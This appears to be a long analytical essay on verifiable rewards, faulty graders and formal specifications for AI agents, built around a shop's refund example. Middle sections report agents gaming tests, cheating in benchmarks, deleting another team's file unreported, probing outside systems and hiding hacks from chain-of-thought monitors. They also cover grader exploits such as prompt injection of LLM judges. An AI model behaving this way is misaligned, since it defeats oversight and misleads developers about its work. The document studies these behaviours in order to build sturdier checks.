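Some of the grading errors were basic. One PHYBench problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the answer key had √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and scored the answer zero. After the experts removed flawed questions and Ansari and colleagues changed the grading, the model's PHYBench score rose from 26.5% to 90.2%.

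The replacement grader was an LLM judge, which compared each answer with a reference that the experts had accepted. It was more accurate than a deterministic checker because the task required recognising equivalent answers. The comparison is incomplete, though, because on PHYBench and three of the other benchmarks the experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. They therefore could not find wrong answers that either kind of grader had passed.

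Even a perfect answer key checks only the final answer, and a model can reach the right number through a faulty derivation. Chandra and colleagues also point out that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into a calculation.

#### Tests, records and screens

The checkers for code, databases and desktops described in the previous section confirm particular facts at the end of a run, but only some of them remain available when the agent does real work. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that a program can score only with privileged information, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition.

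τ-bench has reference states because its designers invented each simulated customer and know what that customer should receive. No such reference exists for a real customer. The shop can therefore train an agent on simulated refunds with a verifiable reward and still have no equivalent score for the refunds it actually issues. It can enforce its rules on each call, as LeanGuard does, and inspect the records for known kinds of error, but neither shows whether the customer should have received a refund or a replacement.

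#### Slow outcomes

For tasks further down the table, slow checks delay training. Each round of training starts from the model that the last round produced, so a developer can run many attempts at once but has to run the rounds one after another. Over a thousand rounds, a check that takes a minute adds about 17 hours. A check that takes a day, such as waiting to see whether a forecast of tomorrow's temperature was right, adds almost three years. Developers can avoid this wait by using old forecasting questions whose answers are known, provided the model has not already read the answers.

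In a research report, the parts a program can check quickly are the least important ones. It can confirm that a cited page exists and contains the number quoted from it, but it can't check whether the report on the new branch leaves out a competitor that is about to open across the street.

Negotiation is also hard to score because nobody can check what a different offer would have achieved. Suppose the shop's agent offers 20 dollars in compensation for a late parcel and the customer accepts. The amount is easy to record, but nobody can rerun the conversation to find out whether she would have taken 10 dollars, or whether an apology and 30 dollars would have kept her as a customer for another five years. A developer could train the agent against simulated customers, but the reward would then measure how well it negotiates with the simulation.

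### What a faulty checker does to training

Training does not require a perfect checker, and a short calculation shows how much a faulty one costs. Let p be the model's true success rate. Let α be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts, and let β be the false-alarm rate, the share of right attempts that it rejects. An attempt can earn a reward of 1 in two ways:

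- It is right, which happens with probability p, and the checker accepts it, with probability 1 − β.
- It is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, and the checker accepts it anyway, with probability α.

Adding the two gives the expected reward:

E[r] = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + p(1 − α − β)

Suppose the model handles 30% of refunds correctly, and the checker passes 5% of wrong attempts and rejects 20% of right ones. Then

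E[r] = 0.05 + 0.30 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275

The score of 27.5% is close to the true 30% only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. About one in eight rewarded attempts is wrong (0.035 out of 0.275).

The factor 1 − α − β, here 0.75, matters more for training. It is the difference between the average reward for a right attempt (0.80) and for a wrong one (0.05). If the true success rate rises to 40%, the score rises to 35%. As long as the factor is positive, right attempts earn more on average and training pushes the model toward them, though the model may need more attempts because the signal is weaker. If α and β add up to 1, right and wrong attempts earn the same on average and the model learns nothing about the task.

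False passes distort rewards most on hard tasks. If the true success rate is 1%, the same checker gives an expected reward of 0.0575, and 86% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

All this assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an attempt is right, so that every wrong attempt has the same 5% chance of passing and every right one the same 20% chance of failing. Real checkers rarely behave like that. A deterministic checker that rejects P/(3√6) once will reject it every time, so if all eight attempts in a group give that answer, all eight fail and more sampling will not help. A model that sometimes writes the equivalent √6P/18 will learn to use that form, which raises its score without making it better at physics.

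False passes that favour one kind of behaviour do more damage. Under the checker above, a careful agent that handles 60% of refunds correctly earns 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.50. If the checker also accepts an untouched database on 60% of the tasks, including some where the customer was owed money, an agent that does nothing earns 0.60. Training would then favour the idle agent, even though the checker may have a low error rate on the careful agent's attempts. To judge whether a checker is safe to train on, a developer therefore has to look for the behaviour it misjudges most, as well as its average error rates.

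### Rubrics and transfer

Where no single answer is right, a developer can break the task into smaller questions. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. If item k has weight w_k, and c_k is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, the score is

S = Σ w_k c_k / Σ w_k

A rubric for a shop's reply to a complaint about a late parcel might give three points for stating the right delivery date, two for offering the compensation the policy allows and one for not blaming the customer. A program can check the date if the reply gives it in a predictable form, but checking whether the reply blames the customer almost certainly needs a judge.

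*PRL-Bench* (2026), a set of research problems in physics, fixes the scores for each answer and rubric item in advance, but GPT-5 decides whether a response has earned them, looking at intermediate results as well as the final answer. The fixed scores limit the judge's discretion, but the result still depends on its opinion, so the reward is not verifiable in the strict sense. The judge's false passes and false alarms affect the score item by item, and each item has its own α and β.

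A rubric can detect faults that checking only the final answer would miss. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to mark answers to problems in which a model must either derive a published result or work out what follows when the theory's conditions change. Given tools, four of the five models tested completed more problems of the second type, but their answers still contained conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

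The same work offers some evidence on whether practice on scored tasks transfers to other tasks. Its software generates physics problems with reference solutions and rubrics. Training on this synthetic data raised the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61% to 72% on FrontierScience, a benchmark from OpenAI. A gain on a separate benchmark is encouraging, but both sets of problems are scientific, and the extra physics practice may have mattered more than the rubrics. The result does not show that training on physics improves performance on unrelated tasks, such as replying to an angry customer.

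### Is the gap growing?

If models learn mainly from tasks that a program can score, they might keep improving on those tasks while improving little on others. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In one test they cite as evidence, leading agents carried out AI research projects and wrote papers about them, but expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

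That result shows that open-ended research was still beyond those agents. It comes from a single round of tests, however, so it cannot show whether the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would show whether it is.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. By his estimate, AI is about two years behind on tasks that are harder to check, and three of his examples have a trend behind them:

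- In a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, models rate each argument and researchers compare the ratings with those of experts. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.
- In a test of research taste, models design experiments to improve an AI system, and better designs reach the same result with less computing power. Progress sped up around the start of 2026.
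- On a benchmark of long legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November.

Todd's explanation is partly that training on easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks, and partly that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer.

These figures are evidence against the idea that progress is limited to tasks a program can check. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody knows how to score, because someone found a way to score each of these benchmarks. The test of research taste measures computing power, and a program can measure that without anyone's opinion. The philosophy benchmark uses experts' ratings as the answer key, so a model would lose marks wherever it correctly disagreed with the experts.

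Fast progress is also compatible with a growing gap. Models went from 0% to 16% of legal tasks in eight months, which is quick, but over the same period they went from solving selected research problems in mathematics to helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. There is no common scale for comparing the two. The size of the gap will depend partly on which tasks are counted until someone repeatedly measures the same open-ended work, using reviewers who do not know which model produced it.

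## What happens when an agent aims at the checker instead of the task?

A checker that accepts an untouched database can reward an agent for doing nothing, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit it. An agent can also learn what a checker tests and produce only that, which is called reward hacking. The formula for a faulty checker's average reward treated the false-pass rate α as fixed, but under reward hacking α depends on the agent's behavior.

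Suppose the shop asks a coding agent for a program that calculates refunds. The program must do ten things, such as subtracting discounts and rounding to the nearest cent. The shop has tests for nine of them, but not for the tenth, which is refusing to refund the same order twice. One agent attempts all ten and gets each right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Another agent ignores the tenth, uses the saved time on the other nine, and gets each of those right 99% of the time.

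| | Agent that attempts all ten | Agent that aims at the nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass the tests | 63% (0.95⁹) | 91% (0.99⁹) |
| Programs that do everything required | 60% (0.95¹⁰) | 0% |
| Faulty programs that the tests accept (α) | 8% | 91% |

Both agents face the same tests. Anyone choosing by test score would pick the agent on the right, even though every program it writes can refund an order twice.

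Reinforcement learning also pushes a model to aim at the checker. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models trained in flawed environments, including some in which the model graded its own work. Models cheated in almost all of these environments. In the self-grading case, they found an exploit by chance, earned a reward for it and then used it more often.

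Repeated attempts can inflate a score even without training. Suppose an agent can always do 50 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It can't do the other 50, but each attempt at one of them has a 2% chance of passing anyway. With one attempt per task, the agent scores about 51. If it can keep trying until an attempt passes, up to 100 times per task, it scores about 93, although it has done only 50 of the tasks.

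### How often agents cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (the lowest of the 20 models), 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

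Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes more than fooling a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which also makes its verdicts hard for outsiders to check.

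The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model searches for a hidden piece of text within set limits. A run counts as cheating if the model goes outside those limits or breaks the rules. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of its 475 runs, and three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of theirs. Most models did not admit to cheating when asked afterwards. AISI used a language model to find cheating in the traces and treats the rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

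Cheating can account for much of a benchmark score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 traces. When not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. NIST, the US standards agency, had earlier found cheating in just 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. This large difference suggests the measured rate depends heavily on which models researchers test, what access the models have and how closely researchers read the traces.

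A task with no honest solution makes cheating easier to identify, because any pass must be a false pass. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, asked about 40 agents running Gemini 4 Argon for the official answers to benchmark problems that did not exist. The agents repeatedly tried to get into a real research institute's systems to find them (IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026)). Because the agents had been told never to give up and shared methods with one another, this is better evidence of what such a group can do than of how often a single agent would try the same thing.

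Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how often agents cheated in 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents running six frontier models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

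### An audit of the graders

In May 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced BenchJack in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* BenchJack is an automated auditor that looks for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. It maps the places where the grader relies on something the agent can influence, lists the design flaws there, and tests them by running the benchmark's official grader. The researchers ran it on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and WebArena. It found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any of the tasks.

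The flaws fall into eight classes. The last column gives an obvious remedy for each.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | Run the grader somewhere the agent cannot change |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | Store the solution elsewhere |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs material that the agent supplied | Treat the agent's work as data, or run it in a separate sandbox |
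| Prompt injection of an LLM judge | The judge may follow text in the agent's answer as an instruction | Separate the answer from the judge's instructions |
| Weak string matching | The right keywords are enough to pass | Require an answer in a fixed format and check its values |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | Check every requirement |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have altered | Have the grader work out the result itself |
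| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not need | Remove that access |

A few of the 219 flaws caused most of the score inflation. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and those behind the near-perfect scores were most often isolation failures and reliance on untrusted output.

BenchJack was trying to cheat, so its scores show what cheating can achieve, not what ordinary agents do. But cheating has inflated at least one published result. The developers of the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, and Wang and colleagues note that the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from existing fixes.

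A coding agent then repaired the benchmarks, which stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and only four repairs had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified was among the benchmarks that remained highly hackable. If a benchmark runs the agent and the grader in the same process, patching the grader's code doesn't separate them, so the benchmark needs a redesign.

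The four benchmarks that held up better had features like strong isolation and fixed formats for results. After up to three rounds of repairs and fresh audits, their share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and BenchJack found no remaining hackable tasks on OSWorld and WebArena. Claude Code powered both the auditor and the repairs, so another attacker might find flaws that it missed in both roles.

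### Training on the check

Reading a model's reasoning is another way to catch reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they act, and they often mention a planned shortcut there. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning. Reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking only an agent's actions and outputs.

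If a monitor can find shortcuts in the reasoning, a developer might want to penalise the model for them during training. Google did this by accident when it gave a penalty for taking shortcuts access to a model's written reasoning, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

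During the run, open discussion of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed about as frequent as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

A reviewer who relied on the model's reasoning would have missed about 11 of every 100 hacks at the start of the run and about 36 by the end. If she had counted how often it mentioned hacking, she would have thought the problem was shrinking.

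This was one small run, and even at its end the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks. The run also doesn't show that every check loses its value once someone trains on it. The model could avoid this penalty either by giving up a shortcut or by not mentioning it. But when the check requires a Lean proof of the right statement, and the kernel is sound, the only way to pass is to prove the statement.

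In *CoT Monitoring*, adding the monitor's verdict to the reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was light. But under enough pressure, the models learned to hide their intent, the blogger thezvi reports in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He concludes that developers should train only on the final output and never on the method they use to detect misbehaviour.

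Anthropic has had similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these accidents make later evidence harder to interpret, because a reviewer who reads misleading reasoning may mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an honest error.

### Making a grader harder to fool

Even a fully isolated grader can have gaps in its tests. Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code that fits only them, but it doesn't add coverage, so the shop's refund program could still refund an order twice without failing a test. Hidden tests also become less secret during training, because each score reveals a little about them, and after thousands of rounds a model can fit tests it has never read.

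Varying the tests can change which behaviour training rewards. Suppose the shop writes the missing tenth test, then runs nine of the ten on each attempt, chosen at random. The agent that skips one requirement now passes only if that test is left out and its program passes the other nine, which happens about 9% of the time (0.1 × 0.91). The agent that attempts all ten still passes 63% of the time. The shop runs no more tests than before, but training now favours the complete program. With only ten tests, the shop might as well run them all, but a developer with thousands of slow tests may not be able to. Random selection can't catch a skipped requirement if nobody thought to write a test for it.

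Telling agents not to cheat also helps, but not reliably. In Kouremetis's tests, the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still earned passes by cheating, and four cheated more under anti-cheating instructions than without them. The kind of cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure, so a reviewer looking only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

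Reviewing traces can catch cheats that leave a correct-looking result, but by then other agents may have copied them. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. On a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. This suggests that a developer running many agents together should remove rejected cheats from the agents' shared record, since labelling a cheat "rejected" doesn't stop others from using it.

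Agents can also help expose cheating. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports a test in which 100 Gemini agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and the exploit spread within 27 minutes. Although the agents were told not to cheat, 14% did, while about a quarter of the group reported the problem.

### Fooling a program and fooling a judge

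An agent that finds the gap in the shop's nine tests can keep submitting programs that refund an order twice until an engineer adds the missing test and runs it on every program that passed earlier.

An LLM judge reading the same code might notice the double refund without being told to look for it. But the judge also reads whatever the agent has written to it, which could include an instruction or just a very confident explanation of why the program is complete. An engineer can tell the judge to ignore one such appeal but can't list every wording that might persuade it.

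BenchJack rated prompt injection of LLM judges among the less severe flaws, though its severity depended on the grading model. Most of the ten benchmarks graded work with programs, so the audit is weak evidence about judges.

A judge's weakness does more harm when its verdicts are used in training. If the verdict determines the reward, a persuasive explanation can score as high as finished work, and the model will produce more such explanations. AISI's monitor, by contrast, looks for cheating in finished test runs. As long as nobody feeds its verdicts back into training, they don't train models to evade it.

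## Who writes the specification, and who checks it?

The shop's refund program could pay twice for one order because nobody had written a test for that case. A proof would not have helped if the specification had also left out a rule against second refunds. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so someone still has to check that the specification describes what the shop wants.

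A specification can be wrong, as with the 30-day limit counted from dispatch, or incomplete. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, considers the rule that stock must never become negative. A program that refuses every reservation satisfies this rule, so Eisele also requires that customers can reserve available stock and that each reservation uses one item.

In *VerusEval* (2026), a specification has a precondition, which the input must meet, and a postcondition, which the output must meet. If no input can meet the precondition, every program satisfies the specification. For example, if a typo makes the shop's rule cover only orders that are both above 100 dollars and below 50, the verifier will accept any refund program.

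An error in a specification is easy to overlook even in a single line of mathematics. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set of points has a highest value. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. The first is faithful. The second is false because it leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point. The third swaps two phrases, so it states only that for every point there is some point at least as high, which is trivially true because every point is at least as high as itself. An attempt to prove the second would fail, but a proof of the third looks just as successful as a proof of the first.

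### One sentence, two rules

Suppose the shop's policy reads "Refund only eligible orders, up to the amount paid." Let a be the amount of a proposed refund on order o, let p(o) be what the customer paid, and let r(o) be what the shop has already refunded. One engineer writes

allow₁(o, a) ⇔ eligible(o) ∧ 0 < a ≤ p(o)

and another writes

allow₂(o, a) ⇔ eligible(o) ∧ 0 < a ≤ p(o) − r(o)

The first applies the limit to each refund, and the second applies it to all refunds on the order together. For an eligible 80-dollar order, they give these verdicts:

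| Already refunded | Proposed refund | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80 | Allow | Allow |
| $0 | $100 | Refuse | Refuse |
| $50 | $30 | Allow | Allow |
| $50 | $50 | Allow | Refuse |

Under the first rule, the shop can pay back 100 dollars on an 80-dollar order. Tests with only one refund per order would never reveal the difference between the two rules. If somebody wrote down both rules and used an SMT solver to search for a request that only one of them allows, the solver would find one at once. The result wouldn't show which rule the shop meant.

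The second rule is clearly the better one here, but the word "eligible" is harder to define. If an engineer defines an eligible order as one with no earlier refund, both rules will refuse the remaining 30 dollars to a customer who has already been refunded 50, and the policy does not settle whether that is right.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a checker for translations into logic that allows for this by giving each sentence a set of admissible readings. The checker certifies a translation if the translation is logically equivalent to at least one reading the checker has derived. If it derived both readings of the refund policy, it could certify both rules.

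### From a draft to a reviewed policy

In autoformalization, a language model translates ordinary language into a formal specification. Usually, the model drafts the rules, people check them clause by clause against the policy, and the system applies the corrected version to every call.

Sankar and colleagues prepared LeanGuard's policies this way. Its 45 rules for τ²-bench take up 583 lines of Lean: 97 for retail, 288 for airlines, 136 for telecom and 62 for shared definitions. That is short enough for one person to read closely, and nobody has to repeat the work for each customer. But the work grows with the number of tools. For the DTap tests, LeanGuard also needed reviewed descriptions of what 199 tools do.

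Two of the finished τ²-bench rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. They were solely responsible for stopping 164 calls, nearly all under a rule about modifying retail orders. Retail was also the only one of the three domains where LeanGuard with feedback lowered overall task success (by 7.9 points), and the stricter rule may be partly why.

The 583 lines also cover only what a monitor can check from tool calls, so they leave out misleading replies. On DTap, some customer-service and travel attacks needed only a harmful reply, and 30.2% of these still succeeded with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it.

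Clause-by-clause review is easier when each rule stays attached to the sentence it came from. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's policy-translation method produces a natural-language version alongside each formal rule. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, also try to reduce how much people have to read. Their system has three stages:

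1. For each sentence of a policy, a language model fills in a fixed template stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition.
2. A compiler that uses no language model turns the templates into access rules and links each rule to its sentence.
3. The system writes each rule back into English, and a separate model call checks whether the original sentence states it. A person reviews the rules that fail.

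On 714 sentences from four public datasets, every template compiled, and 95.7% of the outputs matched the meaning of their source sentences. The other 31 contained errors, and 26 of these were among the roughly 75 sentences that the third stage sent to a person. An earlier system from the same group had checked only the structure of its rules, for example that no rule both allowed and denied the same access. Those checks caught 9.2% of the errors in meaning that the researchers had planted, such as giving a user a patient's whole record when the sentence allowed only the medical identifier.

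Even a correct rule can lose part of its meaning before it is enforced. The software that enforced these rules can't check conditions, so a rule that lets students register for a course before a deadline becomes one that lets them register at any time, with the deadline recorded only in a comment. Habib and colleagues also tested a stricter version that drops such permissions altogether, which would stop students from registering even when registration is open.

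### How accurate are the translations?

Software can immediately check whether a translation is well formed, so this is easier to measure and improve than whether the meaning is right. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, models wrote syntactically valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but none of the studies reported a rate of meaning errors below 10% for open-ended tasks.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured both figures on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two LLM judges gave it at least 9 out of 10. This test agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of a random sample of 59 translations by another system.

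| Translator | Lean accepted | Also judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting model | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83% |

Error messages helped GPT-5.2 more with grammar than with meaning. Averaged over the tool combinations tested, they raised the share of accepted translations by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. A model can often remove an error by changing what the statement claims.

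A word-for-word translation can also go wrong because of a convention in the formal language. One textbook statement concerned a set of matrices that contains the inverse of each of its members. When a matrix has no inverse, Lean's mathematical library defines its inverse as zero, so the translation also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, for which the statement is false. The shop's second refund rule could fail in a similar way. If the database stores a zero when the amount already refunded is unknown, the rule will allow a full refund.

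The newest models did better than the table suggests. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this part of the test, rejected 54 translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 that Lean had accepted. Zhang and colleagues had Opus and one other model review those 54. The reviewers classified just four as real translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. Opus was reviewing some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the ones GPT-5.2 had accepted. Still, this is good evidence that recent models rarely mistranslate a textbook theorem.

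Lean's library already defines most of the terms a textbook theorem needs, but it doesn't define terms from a shop's policy, such as "eligible order". The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which describes a system for translating rules about sequences of events, reports that such missing vocabulary was the main obstacle in translating driving law. For specifications of C programs, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that the tool accepted more of the specifications written by more capable models, but faithfulness did not improve proportionally.

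Results are also lower for programming problems. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing specifications for 581 problems from programming competitions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, while other frontier models managed 51.1–57.8%. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code.

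Translators have particular trouble with text that is mistaken. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions, made each one false, and had eight models translate both versions. One altered step was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). Kimina, a specialised translator, declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the precondition was impossible and the false claim became provable.

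Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction. It was common in all four specialised translators and less common in the four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. *LeanSide* (2026), on a system for checking students' proofs, reports the same pattern. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. If a translator quietly fixed a mistake in the shop's policy, such as a refund limit above the price, the shop would not learn that its written policy was wrong.

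### Rules for a single request

A shop has good reason to review a policy that it will apply thousands of times, but someone who asks a phone to book a table will not read a page of logic first. Systems that formalize individual requests therefore have to rely much more on the translation into logic.

VeriSafe Agent, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, checks the actions of an agent that operates phone apps. In its running example, a user asks the agent to book a table at restaurant R for some time before 7 PM, and to leave things alone if the restaurant has no table then. A language model turns this into three rules:

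1. If the restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00 and a table is available, the agent may reserve.
2. If the reservation succeeds, the task is done.
3. If the restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00 and no table is available, the task is done.

Before the agent taps a button, code inside the app works out what the tap would change, and a deterministic program checks that change against the rules. If the agent has opened restaurant S's page by mistake, the first rule's conditions are false and the program blocks the reservation. App developers have to supply the code that reports these changes, an estimated ten lines per app.

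The rules show how much a translator has to fill in. They specify "today", which the user never said. As written, the third rule would also let the agent stop after finding that 6:30 is taken, even if 6:00 is free. Most users would probably accept the first assumption, but not the second.

The system judged the agent's actions correctly 94.3–98.33% of the time on 300 instructions for 18 apps, with GPT-4o as the translator. Lee and colleagues report an improvement of 20.4–25.6% over checks by a language model. The figures reflect translation and checking together, so they suggest that bad translations seldom led to wrong verdicts on these tasks, whose wording was limited to what the 18 apps can do.

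*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) applies the idea to agents with a wider range of tools. A model turns the user's request into a goal and a list of constraints, written in the logic language Prolog. The model then writes a plan, in which each step has conditions that earlier steps must establish, and a list of text patterns that mark an action as risky. A Prolog program checks each action the agent proposes and approves it, asks the user to confirm it, or blocks it with an explanation.

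On 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, this reduced the failure rate from 77% to 39%. The average quality of the completed work rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale of 0 to 3, and agents corrected themselves after 68% of blocked actions. This is a large improvement for rules that nobody wrote by hand, but an agent that fails on 39% of its tasks still needs supervision.

RefineAct automatically checks only the form of the translation. A Prolog interpreter confirms that the syntax is valid and that the translation contains exactly one goal, and the model tries again if either check fails. If the model omits a constraint, the specification can still pass. The risky patterns can also be incomplete. Batole and colleagues use the example of the Replit deletion, where a pattern matching the database command DROP would have stopped the agent from removing tables. That pattern would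 not match DELETE, which can empty the same tables.

### What a checked proof leaves open

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, reported using Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. The model translated the code into Lean and sometimes into TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

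In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) replied on behalf of Runtime Verification, a formal methods company. They welcomed the result as a way of finding bugs but argued, for two reasons, that it did not show the code to be correct.

A model's description of code may not match the code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent. Claude produced essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's implementation. Across leading models in the benchmark, descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

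Second, a theorem may be true but useless. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove, which is reward hacking applied to the specification.

Neither problem makes the 16 fixes less valuable. An engineer can confirm a suspected bug by running the real program, so a mistake in the formal description wastes only some time. But running the program can't confirm a proof that the description contains no bugs. Engineers can reduce the risk that the description and the program differ by running both on the same random inputs, as Cedar's developers do, or by translating the code with a tool whose rules they have verified.

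A mathematical proof doesn't have to match a separate program, but readers can still misunderstand what someone has proved. The Xena post of November 2026 concludes that a paper's Lean code is important evidence, but that readers must first test the code if AI wrote it, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's manuscripts. The post responds to two opposite reactions to those manuscripts: that any paper with Lean code must be correct, and that Lean's past bugs and AI's tendency to game checks make the code nearly worthless.

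One such test is to compare the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper. Xena, quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), gives the example of paper 194, which presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena calls that an impressive achievement, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume it covered the whole conjecture.

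### Testing a specification

*ToolGuardian* (2026), on a rule-based system for vetting agents' tools, recommends testing policies much as engineers test programs.

An engineer can start by testing a specification on cases whose correct verdicts are known. Agarwal and colleagues made specifications executable so that they could run them on examples, including inputs that competitors had written to break one another's programs. In one example, a program must find the first 20 in the sorted list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. A specification that accepts the position of the last 20 is too weak. One that requires each number to be larger than the one before is too strong, because it rejects the list itself. Adding more varied cases lowered the models' scores, so a short list of cases makes specifications look better than they are. For the refund rules, the test works only if someone thinks to include a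 case with a second refund.

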